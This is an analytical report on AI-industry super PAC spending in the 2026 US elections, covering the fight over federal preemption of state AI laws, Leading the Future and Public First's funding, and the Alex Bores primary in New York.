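Many opponents of preemption object mainly that Congress has little to replace the state laws with. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills and was updated in January 2026, listed one enacted federal law, the Take It Down Act on intimate images shared without consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote during the moratorium debate that a ban on state laws without a federal plan would bring "the worst of both worlds", with neither the states nor Congress able to protect the public.

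Some supporters of preemption accept the point. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who became a leading advocate of the moratorium in the House, had said a few months earlier that "we can't preempt something with nothing". The firm's answer is its roadmap, which is more substantial than the moratorium. On catastrophic risk, though, the roadmap would replace several binding duties with possible government tests.

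The states also enacted 238 laws on technology policy in 2024, while Congress enacted one, by Perault and Ramaswamy's count. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, points to California's 2018 data privacy law. The industry warned then about a patchwork of state laws and asked for a national one, but Congress had still not passed one six years later. Wiener accuses companies of asking states to wait for Congress while blocking bills there. Given this history, a company that gets state rules removed may not face federal ones for a long time.

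States can also copy each other and correct their own mistakes. New York amended its law to be closer to California's before it took effect, so the two largest state efforts on advanced AI now have similar rules. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI act, then campaigned to amend it and supported a federal moratorium, and the legislature postponed the act. Supporters of preemption can fairly say the episode was costly for companies that had begun to prepare. It also shows that a state can back away from a mistake more quickly than Congress usually can.

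Support for states' power to regulate AI crosses party lines. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, against limits on state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also planned to go ahead with his own AI protections for consumers.

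### Where the rival camps agree

The two sides are closer on policy than their election campaigns make them look. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that if Washington can produce a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption is "a natural part of our constitutional order". Vlasto also wants a national framework and accepts some safeguards. Both networks support protections for children online.

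Public First has fought attempts to override state AI laws and would accept preemption only as part of a full federal regulatory system. Leading the Future's main goal is a single national standard, which could contain few rules under the firm's plan.

Anthropic is closer to Public First, which it helped to fund. It endorsed SB 53, and Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He also sympathized with the wish to simplify state rules, so Anthropic doesn't reject a national standard in principle. Its record is not perfectly consistent, because it belonged to TechNet, a trade group that asked in 2025 for a moratorium on state laws for the most advanced models until national standards existed. But a trade group's members don't necessarily agree with all its requests, and Anthropic did not mention preemption in its own advice to the White House that year.

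OpenAI and the firm both supported preemption in 2025, but OpenAI wanted a voluntary framework alongside it, while the firm later accepted some compulsory disclosure. The firm also cares more about open models and exemptions for small developers, which matter more to its portfolio companies than to a large company that sells access to its own models. Altman said he still wanted some safeguards as systems grew more powerful, preferably narrow ones that could change quickly.

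A federal copy of SB 53 would show how much of the dispute is about state power. It would meet the firm's two main public aims by ending the patchwork of state rules for the largest developers and sparing most start-ups. It would also require the safety plans and incident reports that the firm left out of its roadmap.

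## How Leading the Future chooses races and spends

Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on 50 House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle, about three-quarters of it in primaries. The central super PAC left the advertising to affiliates. Most of the money went through two affiliates, one for each party, and their ads rarely mentioned AI.

### The parts of the network

The central committee registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025, ten days before its public launch. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, who was still a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake when the network launched, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

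The table combines Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's tracker, with a complaint the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed with the FEC in May.

| Part | Purpose | Who runs it or signs its reports | Disclosed gifts from outside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, super PAC | Collects and distributes money | Moffatt and Vlasto | $75.1m |
| Think Big, super PAC | Democratic candidates | Vlasto, treasurer | $500,000 from Ron Conway |
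| American Mission, super PAC | Republican candidates | Britney Gonzalez, treasurer | $250,000 from Joe Lonsdale's company |
| Building the Future, super PAC | Candidates who favour data centres | Not given | None reported by 30 September 2026 |
| American Mission Florida, state committee | Byron Donalds for governor | Not given | None |
| Build American AI, nonprofit | Campaigns on AI policy | Nathan Leamer, director | Secret |

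The party arms let donors help only their own side. Conway, a Democratic donor, gave to Think Big, and Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir, gave to American Mission. But both arms depend on the central committee, which gave each $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026, according to Transformer. It gave each another $10 million between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Florida committee received $3 million early in 2026.

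NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025, but this is inconsistent with the super PAC's accounts. Leading the Future received $50.3 million that year and had $39.3 million left at the end. Of the roughly $11 million it spent, $10 million went to the party arms.

### Receipts and cash

Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million. These four supplied about 99% of the network's disclosed money. The table's figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from the committee's own report, Leading the Future (2026), and the spring figures come from Axios.

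| Central committee | Received | Paid out | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2025 | $50.3m | $11.0m | $39.3m |
| January–March 2026 | $25.2m | $13.4m | $51.1m |
| April–June 2026 | No large gifts | About $20m | $31.5m |

The committee received no donations from July to September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The whole network reported $34 million in cash in October. It had just over $20 million left after the election, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

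In February 2026 the network told The New York Times that another $25 million from the Brockmans would arrive by the end of March, but it never came. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it. Andreessen Horowitz's founders did not make up the shortfall.

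Several published totals are too high. In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios. That is nearly twice what the filings show, though it may include promised gifts and money for the nonprofit. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint puts the total at more than $125 million, but it appears to count the same $50 million twice, once from the founders and once from their firm. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million seems to include a $5 million transfer from the central committee to Think Big. Without that transfer, the disclosed gifts come to about $75.9 million.

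### How it picks candidates

Moffatt and Vlasto say they judge candidates by "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". Think Big and American Mission say in almost identical words that they support candidates with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and oppose those without one. Many candidates backed by AI super PACs have put friendly language about AI on their campaign websites, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which is an easy way to signal agreement.

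A candidate's record on state AI laws clearly mattered in one case. Think Big spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. That was essentially all the network spent against any candidate.

The central committee gave its two party arms equal amounts, but the network spent more supporting Republican candidates ($18.8 million) than Democratic ones ($10.6 million). The $8.2 million difference equals what Think Big spent against Bores in a Democratic primary, where any winner would be a Democrat. Working with both parties also caused friction with both. The new super PAC had irked the White House by October 2025, according to an NBC News report that the Campaign Legal Center cites. In April 2026, advocacy groups urged a group of Democrats in a letter to refuse its support. David Sacks, a White House adviser, backed a separate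 group that planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda.

The network usually spends in the primary of the party likely to win the seat, and often on a candidate who is already ahead, as Duong (2026) found for both Leading the Future and Fairshake. Money has the most effect when no incumbent is running. By late February, American Mission had spent about $747,000 to help Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open House seat in Texas. That was nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf in the primary. In Illinois, Think Big supported Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean for House seats whose incumbents were running for the Senate. It also spent about $1 million each on Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, incumbents in safe Democratic seats in New York.

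The network then spent about $10 million in the general election. Nearly half of it supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a competitive race in South Carolina, and most of the rest went to safe seats. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), reporter Matt Sledge suggested that the aim might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can sometimes stop a regulation. Such allies would help the network block strict federal rules but would do much less for preemption, which has to pass both chambers.

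Committee posts seem to matter less to Leading the Future than to Fairshake. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million to protect Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator on the Banking Committee, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Three of the seven candidates who received the most support from Leading the Future, Jackson, Bean and Ben McAdams of Utah, were former House members trying to return, so they had no committee posts during the campaign. AI bills also go through several committees, so a seat on any one is worth less to a donor.

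### What the advertisements say

In Utah, an online advertisement from Think Big told voters they could trust McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted Gober as a "MAGA warrior". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat of more than 300 online video campaigns, showed that Leading the Future funded both advertisements and that neither mentioned AI.

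Think Big's advertisements for Jackson and Bean praised their old votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It attacked Bores over the work that Palantir, his former employer, did for the federal immigration agency ICE. Lonsdale, one of the network's own backers, helped create Palantir.

Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, told NBC News that the debate over AI was still at an early stage and would develop over future elections, according to a summary by Political Bytes (2026). His comment suggests that few people were choosing candidates by their position on AI yet. Axios similarly found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The Texas Tribune offers a less flattering explanation, that most voters are sceptical of AI and do not want data centres in their communities.

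Public First also left AI out of advertisements that Koltai examined, although it campaigns for safeguards that many voters want, so unpopularity can't be the whole reason for avoiding the subject. In Texas its super PACs supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred without mentioning AI. Both networks seem to have concluded that primary voters care more about party loyalty, health care and immigration. But leaving AI out helps Leading the Future more, because many voters might object to its aims if they knew them.

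The network made its public case for AI through Build American AI, which hides its donors, while the committees with named donors mostly talked about other things. In April 2026 Build American AI paid for an Instagram video in which Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers, stood in front of an American flag and called for investment in "American-made AI". Strahle labelled the video as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it, according to Lorenz (2026), in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*. Leamer has said that such messages work better when they emphasise the revival of American manufacturing or tools that help consumers.

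### The Delaware companies

By late October 2026, American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through a company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had spent $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that more than $30 million of the network's spending had gone through these new Delaware companies, a finding summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The public can see who gave the money and which candidates it supported, but routing it through these companies hides which agencies, pollsters and consultants did the work.

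In its complaint, which covers the first $10.6 million, the Campaign Legal Center says that both companies were formed on 30 October 2025 and used private mailboxes in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any apparent client outside the network. The super PACs reported paying them for television advertising, polling, research, text messages, direct mail and banking fees, a range that the Center calls unusual for one vendor, let alone a new one.

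Federal law requires a committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. It usually does not have to name the subcontractors that a vendor hires. The FEC allowed this in 1983, in advice to Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, after considering three facts about the campaign's media vendor:

- It was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
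- It had negotiated its contract at arm's length.
- It did not have to work only for the campaign and expected to have other clients.

The FEC has since acted against campaigns that used a vendor to hide a payment. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid for phone calls through his media firm because the company making them had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support.

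The strongest evidence in the complaint is the companies' lack of other clients. It offers less evidence on whether the companies are separate from the super PACs, because it does not identify either company's owners or staff. It cites their shared formation date and similar addresses as evidence of a common origin. In the Bachmann case, by contrast, the FEC's lawyers could show that the vendor's head held a post in the campaign.

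The commissioners have also disagreed about the rule. In 2022 three of them voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when its vendor merely passed the money on. On that view, the current complaint could fail if Summit Ridge and Lantern did real work, such as planning the advertising or supervising the agencies. The Campaign Legal Center considers this reading wrong and has gone to court over the dismissal.

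Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors may have wanted to avoid attention for working against AI regulation. They may also have feared losing clients, since politicians press consultants to work for only one party. Knowing who the vendors were would help outsiders check whether a super PAC and a candidate were coordinating illegally through the same consultant, though the complaint does not allege that here. The Campaign Legal Center has also filed similar complaints outside the AI industry, against a super PAC active in Democratic primaries and a Republican House candidate in Texas.

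Leading the Future told WIRED that its methods were legal and did not respond to The Intercept. The FEC has not had enough commissioners to act on the complaint. If the Senate confirms both nominees, the FEC will have four commissioners, and all four will have to agree to open an investigation.

### Differences from Fairshake

Leading the Future followed Fairshake's method with much less money. The Fairshake figures below come from White, except for its cash figure, which comes from Particle.news' *Tech-Backed PACs and Trump’s MAGA Inc. Enter 2026 With Huge War Chests*.

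| | Fairshake and allies | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Crypto companies and a16z | a16z's founders and the Brockmans |
| Cash at the start of 2026 | About $193m | $39m–50m |
| Spent on races in the cycle | $154.5m | $37.6m |
| Races | 93, by its own count | 50 |
| Average per race | $1.7m | $0.75m |

Fairshake also has a broader set of donors than Leading the Future. Coinbase, Ripple and Uniswap, all of which the firm has invested in, have given Fairshake more than $81 million since January 2025, by Duong's count. OpenAI as a company gave Leading the Future nothing, and Perplexity's $100,000 was the only gift to the central committee from an AI company. When the Brockmans stopped giving, the network lost the source of a third of its money and had no similar donor to replace them.

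The crypto groups also attacked more candidates. They spent more than $2 million against each of at least four candidates this cycle, while Leading the Future attacked only Bores. By October, crypto and AI super PACs had both spent in 24 races, most often through Fairshake's Republican arm and American Mission, according to White. Advice from Vlasto or a shared preference for likely winners could explain some of that overlap.

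Public opinion was a bigger problem for the AI network than it had been for Fairshake. Few Americans had used crypto by 2024, and a candidate could accept Fairshake's help without many voters caring. AI companies need data centres, which people can see and object to. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". In a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, commissioned the poll, and people don't always vote the way they tell pollsters they will.

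Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of direct spending by Leading the Future and Public First had gone to competitive general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Leading the Future still had over $20 million after the election, so it could have spent more. It may have feared that its support would hurt candidates in close races, as Claypool's explanation implies, or it may have saved the money because its donors had stopped giving.

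## The 2026 primaries and the contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026, by Sledge's count. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, the New York Democrat Alex Bores, who lost. Nearly everyone else they supported won, though many were ahead before the money arrived.

### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

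Texas and North Carolina held their primaries on 3 March and Illinois on 17 March. The sums below come from the filings that Transformer lists.

| Candidate and House seat | Leading the Future spent | Result | Position before the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R), Texas 10th | $0.75m | Won | Crowded field, open seat |
| Jessica Steinmann (R), Texas 8th | $0.51m | Won | Crowded field, open seat |
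| Tom Sell (R), Texas 19th | $0.58m | Won runoff | Far ahead after the first round |
| Jace Yarbrough (R), Texas 32nd | $0.13m | Won | First in the first round |
| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st | $0.51m | Won | The party's nominee in 2024 |
| Melissa Bean (D), Illinois 8th | $1.1m | Won | Former member of Congress |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D), Illinois 2nd | $1.4m | Lost | Former member of Congress |

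American Mission, the network's Republican arm, stayed out of the first round in Sell's district, The Texas Tribune reported. It started spending on Sell only after he took 40% of the vote, more than twice as much as anyone else. It started spending on Yarbrough the day after he finished first, and the runner-up later withdrew. The money was more likely to matter for Gober and Steinmann. American Mission paid for nearly half of Gober's advertising, but it is hard to say how much that helped without polls from before the campaign.

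Bean had a much bigger supporter than Think Big, the network's Democratic arm. Elect Chicago Women, a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other House candidate, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Jackson lost despite getting more from Think Big than Bean did.

Shaw (2026) reported in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* that the network had won nearly all its races by April. In May it was doing better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). By early July, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries, two were still awaiting theirs, and only Jackson had lost.

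The choice of candidates explains much of this record. In April the network pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, all in reliably Republican districts. President Trump had already endorsed two of them, according to Fox News. Two of the network's Democrats, Val Hoyle of Oregon and Rob Menendez of New Jersey, were sitting members of Congress. In Massachusetts, Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a primary where he led by 15 to 20 points. On the morning of the general election, White found no underdogs among the candidates of the major crypto and AI networks. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits".

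### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. The group's central organisation is the nonprofit Public First Action. The network's super PACs are Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

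Public First Action had raised at least $50 million by April, according to Shaw, and more than $80 million by 30 June. About $20 million of that arrived in the ten days around the New York primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic contributed $20 million of the June total, in February, so about three-quarters came from other donors, whom the nonprofit does not have to name. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July.

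When it announced the July gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Its February announcement (Anthropic, 2026) did not mention this condition, though the condition may have applied from the start. In that announcement, Anthropic promised to support public education about AI, but also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. Bloomberg took the gift for election money and headlined its report *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

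Even if Public First Action keeps to the condition, Anthropic's money can still help the election campaign indirectly, because a nonprofit that can pay for its educational work with $40 million from one donor can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Outsiders can't check how much this matters. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* showed that the three super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million and spending $20.8 million on races. The difference presumably came from the nonprofit in transfers that were not yet public.

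Some money from people at Anthropic went to elections openly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs, according to Sledge. Anthropic also set up an ordinary company PAC in April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. Anthropic denied this in February, saying that good rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself and should leave smaller developers alone. The critics and Anthropic could both be right, since a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests would cost a company that already does so less than it would cost some of its competitors.

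Public First had supported candidates in 11 races by early July, and all except Bores won. Its largest early expense outside New York was about $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. In Texas it spent almost $480,000 on the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, about $234,000 on the Republican Alex Mealer and close to $150,000 on the Democrat Colin Allred.

Allred wanted a federal framework that left state AI laws in place, which was close to Public First's position. Mealer wanted uniform national rules and offered to help write President Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Public First had therefore helped a candidate whose position on its main issue was closer to Leading the Future's. It may have valued her general support for safeguards, or wanted Republican allies.

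### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores, 35, is a former computer engineer who sits in the New York State Assembly, where he co-wrote the RAISE Act. He worked for Palantir and says he left because of its work on immigration enforcement. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan held by Jerry Nadler, who was retiring.

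Several of Bores's opponents were better known or better connected. The Nation (2026) reported that Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, had worked for Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg and had both men's endorsement. Jack Schlossberg is a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway is a lawyer known for his attacks on Trump.

In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat Bores. Its stated reason was that Congress, not the states, should lead on AI regulation, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). But the network spent nothing against Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centres. In another New York primary, Think Big spent $289,695 supporting Yvette Clarke, a congresswoman who had proposed new rules for AI in housing,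 employment and credit.

Bores stood out because he helped write a state law and then, as Shaw reports, resisted the industry's campaign to weaken it. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the spending was partly a warning to other politicians. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that it was meant to show legislators they would become targets if they led a push for AI rules without the industry. Bores had complained of the same thing. This explanation fits the network's choices better than the network's stated reason does.

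### What the advertisements said

Before the attacks began, Bores expected them to have little to do with AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). An early advertisement did warn of a patchwork of state AI rules, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), but Think Big then turned to Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE. This was a more promising line of attack in a Democratic primary, although Bores could reply that he had quit Palantir over that work.

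Later the network attacked his donors. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate on 4 June were about Bores. Two supported him, but in the first, Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The charge had some basis by then, because groups backed by Anthropic money were spending millions to support him. But they had joined the race only after Think Big attacked him. Think Big had already spent $1.1 million when Jobs and Democracy PAC announced its first $450,000 in February, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

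In other districts, both networks mostly kept AI out of their ads. In Manhattan, their fight became a news story, and Bores used it to present himself as the candidate who would regulate a technology that worried many voters. Fortune judged that the attacks seemed to have raised his standing. A strategist who supported Lasher joked that he sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was secretly working with Bores.

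### The spending, month by month

The table combines Transformer's figures with Sledge's total for the two networks. The row for the period after 3 June shows the totals minus the earlier spending.

| Period | Think Big, against Bores | Public First's network, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $0.1m | None |
| January 2026 | $0.6m | None |
| February | $0.9m | $0.5m |
| March to 3 June | $2.5m | $2.5m |
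| After 3 June | $4.0m | $10.1m |
| Total | $8.2m | $13.1m |

Think Big spent about $0.8 million of the $2.5 million in March. It then bought a large amount of advertising in early June. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) puts its spending for the year at $6.5 million by 8 June, up from about $4 million less than a week earlier.

Public First spent even more heavily at the end. The payments White lists for 15 to 18 June, in the last full week before the vote, include about $3.6 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC in support of Bores, though several are identical and some may be duplicates. Think Big's only listed payment against him in those four days was $70,738 for a mailing.

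Published totals for the race range from about $20 million to $27 million. They agree that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million and differ on how much AI safety groups spent for Bores:

- Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First.
- Stan puts Leading the Future's spending at $8.1 million and Public First's at about $15 million.
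- Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the super PACs that favoured AI safety.

Stan's figure is probably too high for Public First alone. Citation Needed's July total for Public First's spending on all Democrats was $15.6 million, including about $1.8 million on Foushee and Allred. That leaves at most about $13.8 million for Bores, which is consistent with Sledge's figure.

But $15 million is close to the total for all the AI safety groups. You Can Push Back, another super PAC, spent about $2 million for Bores. Dream NYC spent at least $580,000, and one Anthropic employee had given it $290,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer. Guardrails Alliance spent $285,000. With Public First's $13.1 million, the total is about $16 million. Adding most of the $3.5 million pledged by Chris Larsen, the Ripple co-founder and an Anthropic investor, would bring it to Rogelberg's $19 million.

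OpenAI itself gave Leading the Future nothing, and Anthropic says that nobody may use its gifts for elections, so the common description of the race as a fight between the two companies is misleading in one respect. Employees of both companies also gave to Bores. By early June, Transformer had counted $186,000 in direct gifts to him from Anthropic's employees and $57,500 from OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on him.

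Lasher had no large AI donors, but a super PAC funded solely by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Including that money, outside groups spent more than $300 per vote cast. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, ranked the race as the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

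### The polls and the result

In March the two networks gave Transformer conflicting polls, which it published in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Public First's poll put Bores in first place with 20%. Leading the Future's poll put him at 11%, behind Schlossberg and Conway and ahead of Lasher. A poll for Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11%. Each network had a reason to publish a poll suggesting that its advertisements were working.

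Polls by the same pollster are safer to compare. GQR had Bores at 11% around the end of February and 26% in mid-May, so his support more than doubled during the attacks. But in the same polls Lasher rose from 11% to 23%, with no AI money for or against him, while Schlossberg fell from 25% to 14%. Bores probably gained from Schlossberg's decline as well as from the publicity.

The vote on 23 June was close.

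| Candidate | Emerson College poll, 16–17 May | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 22% | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11% | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| George Conway | 10% | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others | 5% | 10,006 | 9.3% |
| Undecided | 32% | | |

Lasher had 52% of his and Bores's combined support in the Emerson poll and 53% of their combined vote in the primary five weeks later. The balance between them hardly changed, even though most of the AI money for and against Bores was spent in those five weeks. Perhaps the two sides' advertisements cancelled each other out, or perhaps few voters paid attention to either.

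The poll had only 425 respondents, so it could easily have missed a shift of a few points. Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters, or one in 20, had switched to him. The attacks could have lost him that many votes, but so could Bloomberg's $10 million or Lasher's strength on the Upper East Side, where many observers had expected Bores to win.

Bores might also have done worse if Leading the Future had ignored him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash had taken him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The earliest published poll, by the pollster that Leading the Future used, had him at 9% in early February. Think Big had already spent about $1 million by then, so there is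 no good measure of his support before the attacks. Calvin's account is plausible, because Bores was a little-known legislator who gained national publicity and about $16 million of help that he probably wouldn't have attracted otherwise. But that doesn't show whether he gained more votes from the fight than he lost.

### How each side read the result

Bores, Leading the Future's only target, had lost, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. The network did not celebrate publicly. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin thought the network held back because it knew it had not caused the defeat. It may also have had little to celebrate, because the winner had co-sponsored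 the same law as Bores.

Lasher told supporters on election night that he would not take his "cues" from either of the "two big AI companies" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He had co-sponsored an AI law that Bores wrote, so if Leading the Future wanted a member for Manhattan who opposed state AI laws, it did not get one. Congress did lose a possible AI specialist in Bores, who had more experience writing such legislation than Lasher.

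Public First spent heavily on the primary and lost, but the defeat helped it raise money. A week later, Carson said the project to counter "anti-regulatory voices" was "winning", and the network's organisers attributed its $20 million in new gifts to anger at spending against candidates who favoured regulation. Kovacevich was less impressed, saying Public First had wanted to claim that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion" but could not.

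Neither side can say that voters decided the race on AI. All the leading groups in the AI fight talked about AI, but it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But many people can dislike AI without choosing a candidate because of it, and voters had little reason to choose between Bores and Lasher on AI, since both wanted to regulate it.

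It is harder to judge whether the spending deterred other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI safety bill now knows that the industry may spend $8 million on attacks, but also that donors on the other side may spend twice as much in reply. On the night Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, won his state senate race after refusing White House demands to drop an AI transparency bill and criticising AI super PACs in his campaign. Axios concluded that opposing the industry did not seem to be "politically toxic". One state race is weak evidence for that, and election results would not show whether other legislators had quietly dropped their bills.

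Leading the Future attacked no other candidate for the rest of the cycle, although it had the money to do so. This suggests that it did not see the contest as a model for other races.

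## The November 2026 results and how to score them

In November 2026, the crypto and AI campaigns that Andreessen Horowitz funded each lost their most expensive general-election race. Crypto groups spent $64 million in Ohio trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Leading the Future spent close to $5 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Fairshake still reported that it had backed the winner in 92% of its races, and that figure was roughly correct.

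### The AI races

By White's count on the morning of the election, AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. A single win rate can't describe that total because it combines spending by groups that opposed each other, such as those for and against Alex Bores in New York. His primary probably also explains why the total seems to lean towards Democrats, by $50.2 million to $28.8 million. White sorts spending by the party it helps, and in a Democratic primary either side's money helps a Democrat.

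Leading the Future spent only about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. The table covers the closer races that it or Public First entered during the cycle. The figures come from White and from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

| Seat | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Lost to Annie Andrews (D), 46.7% to 51.1% |
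| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, $0.59m for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost to Sam Forstag (D), 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $0.51m for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $0.61m against her in the general election | Lost to Don Davis (D), 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, $0.26m for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First, $0.86m for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
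| Colorado 8th | Public First, $0.60m against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $0.96m for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $0.27m for Pete Ricketts (R) | Beat Dan Osborn (independent), 50.3% to 43.7% |

The vote shares for Montana and North Carolina are from the morning after the election, before counting had finished. Flint and Buckhout had both conceded by then.

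Leading the Future therefore lost three of its four closer races, winning only the one in which it had backed a Democrat. Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But two of the Republicans Public First had supported, Singer and Marques, also lost. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2.1 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

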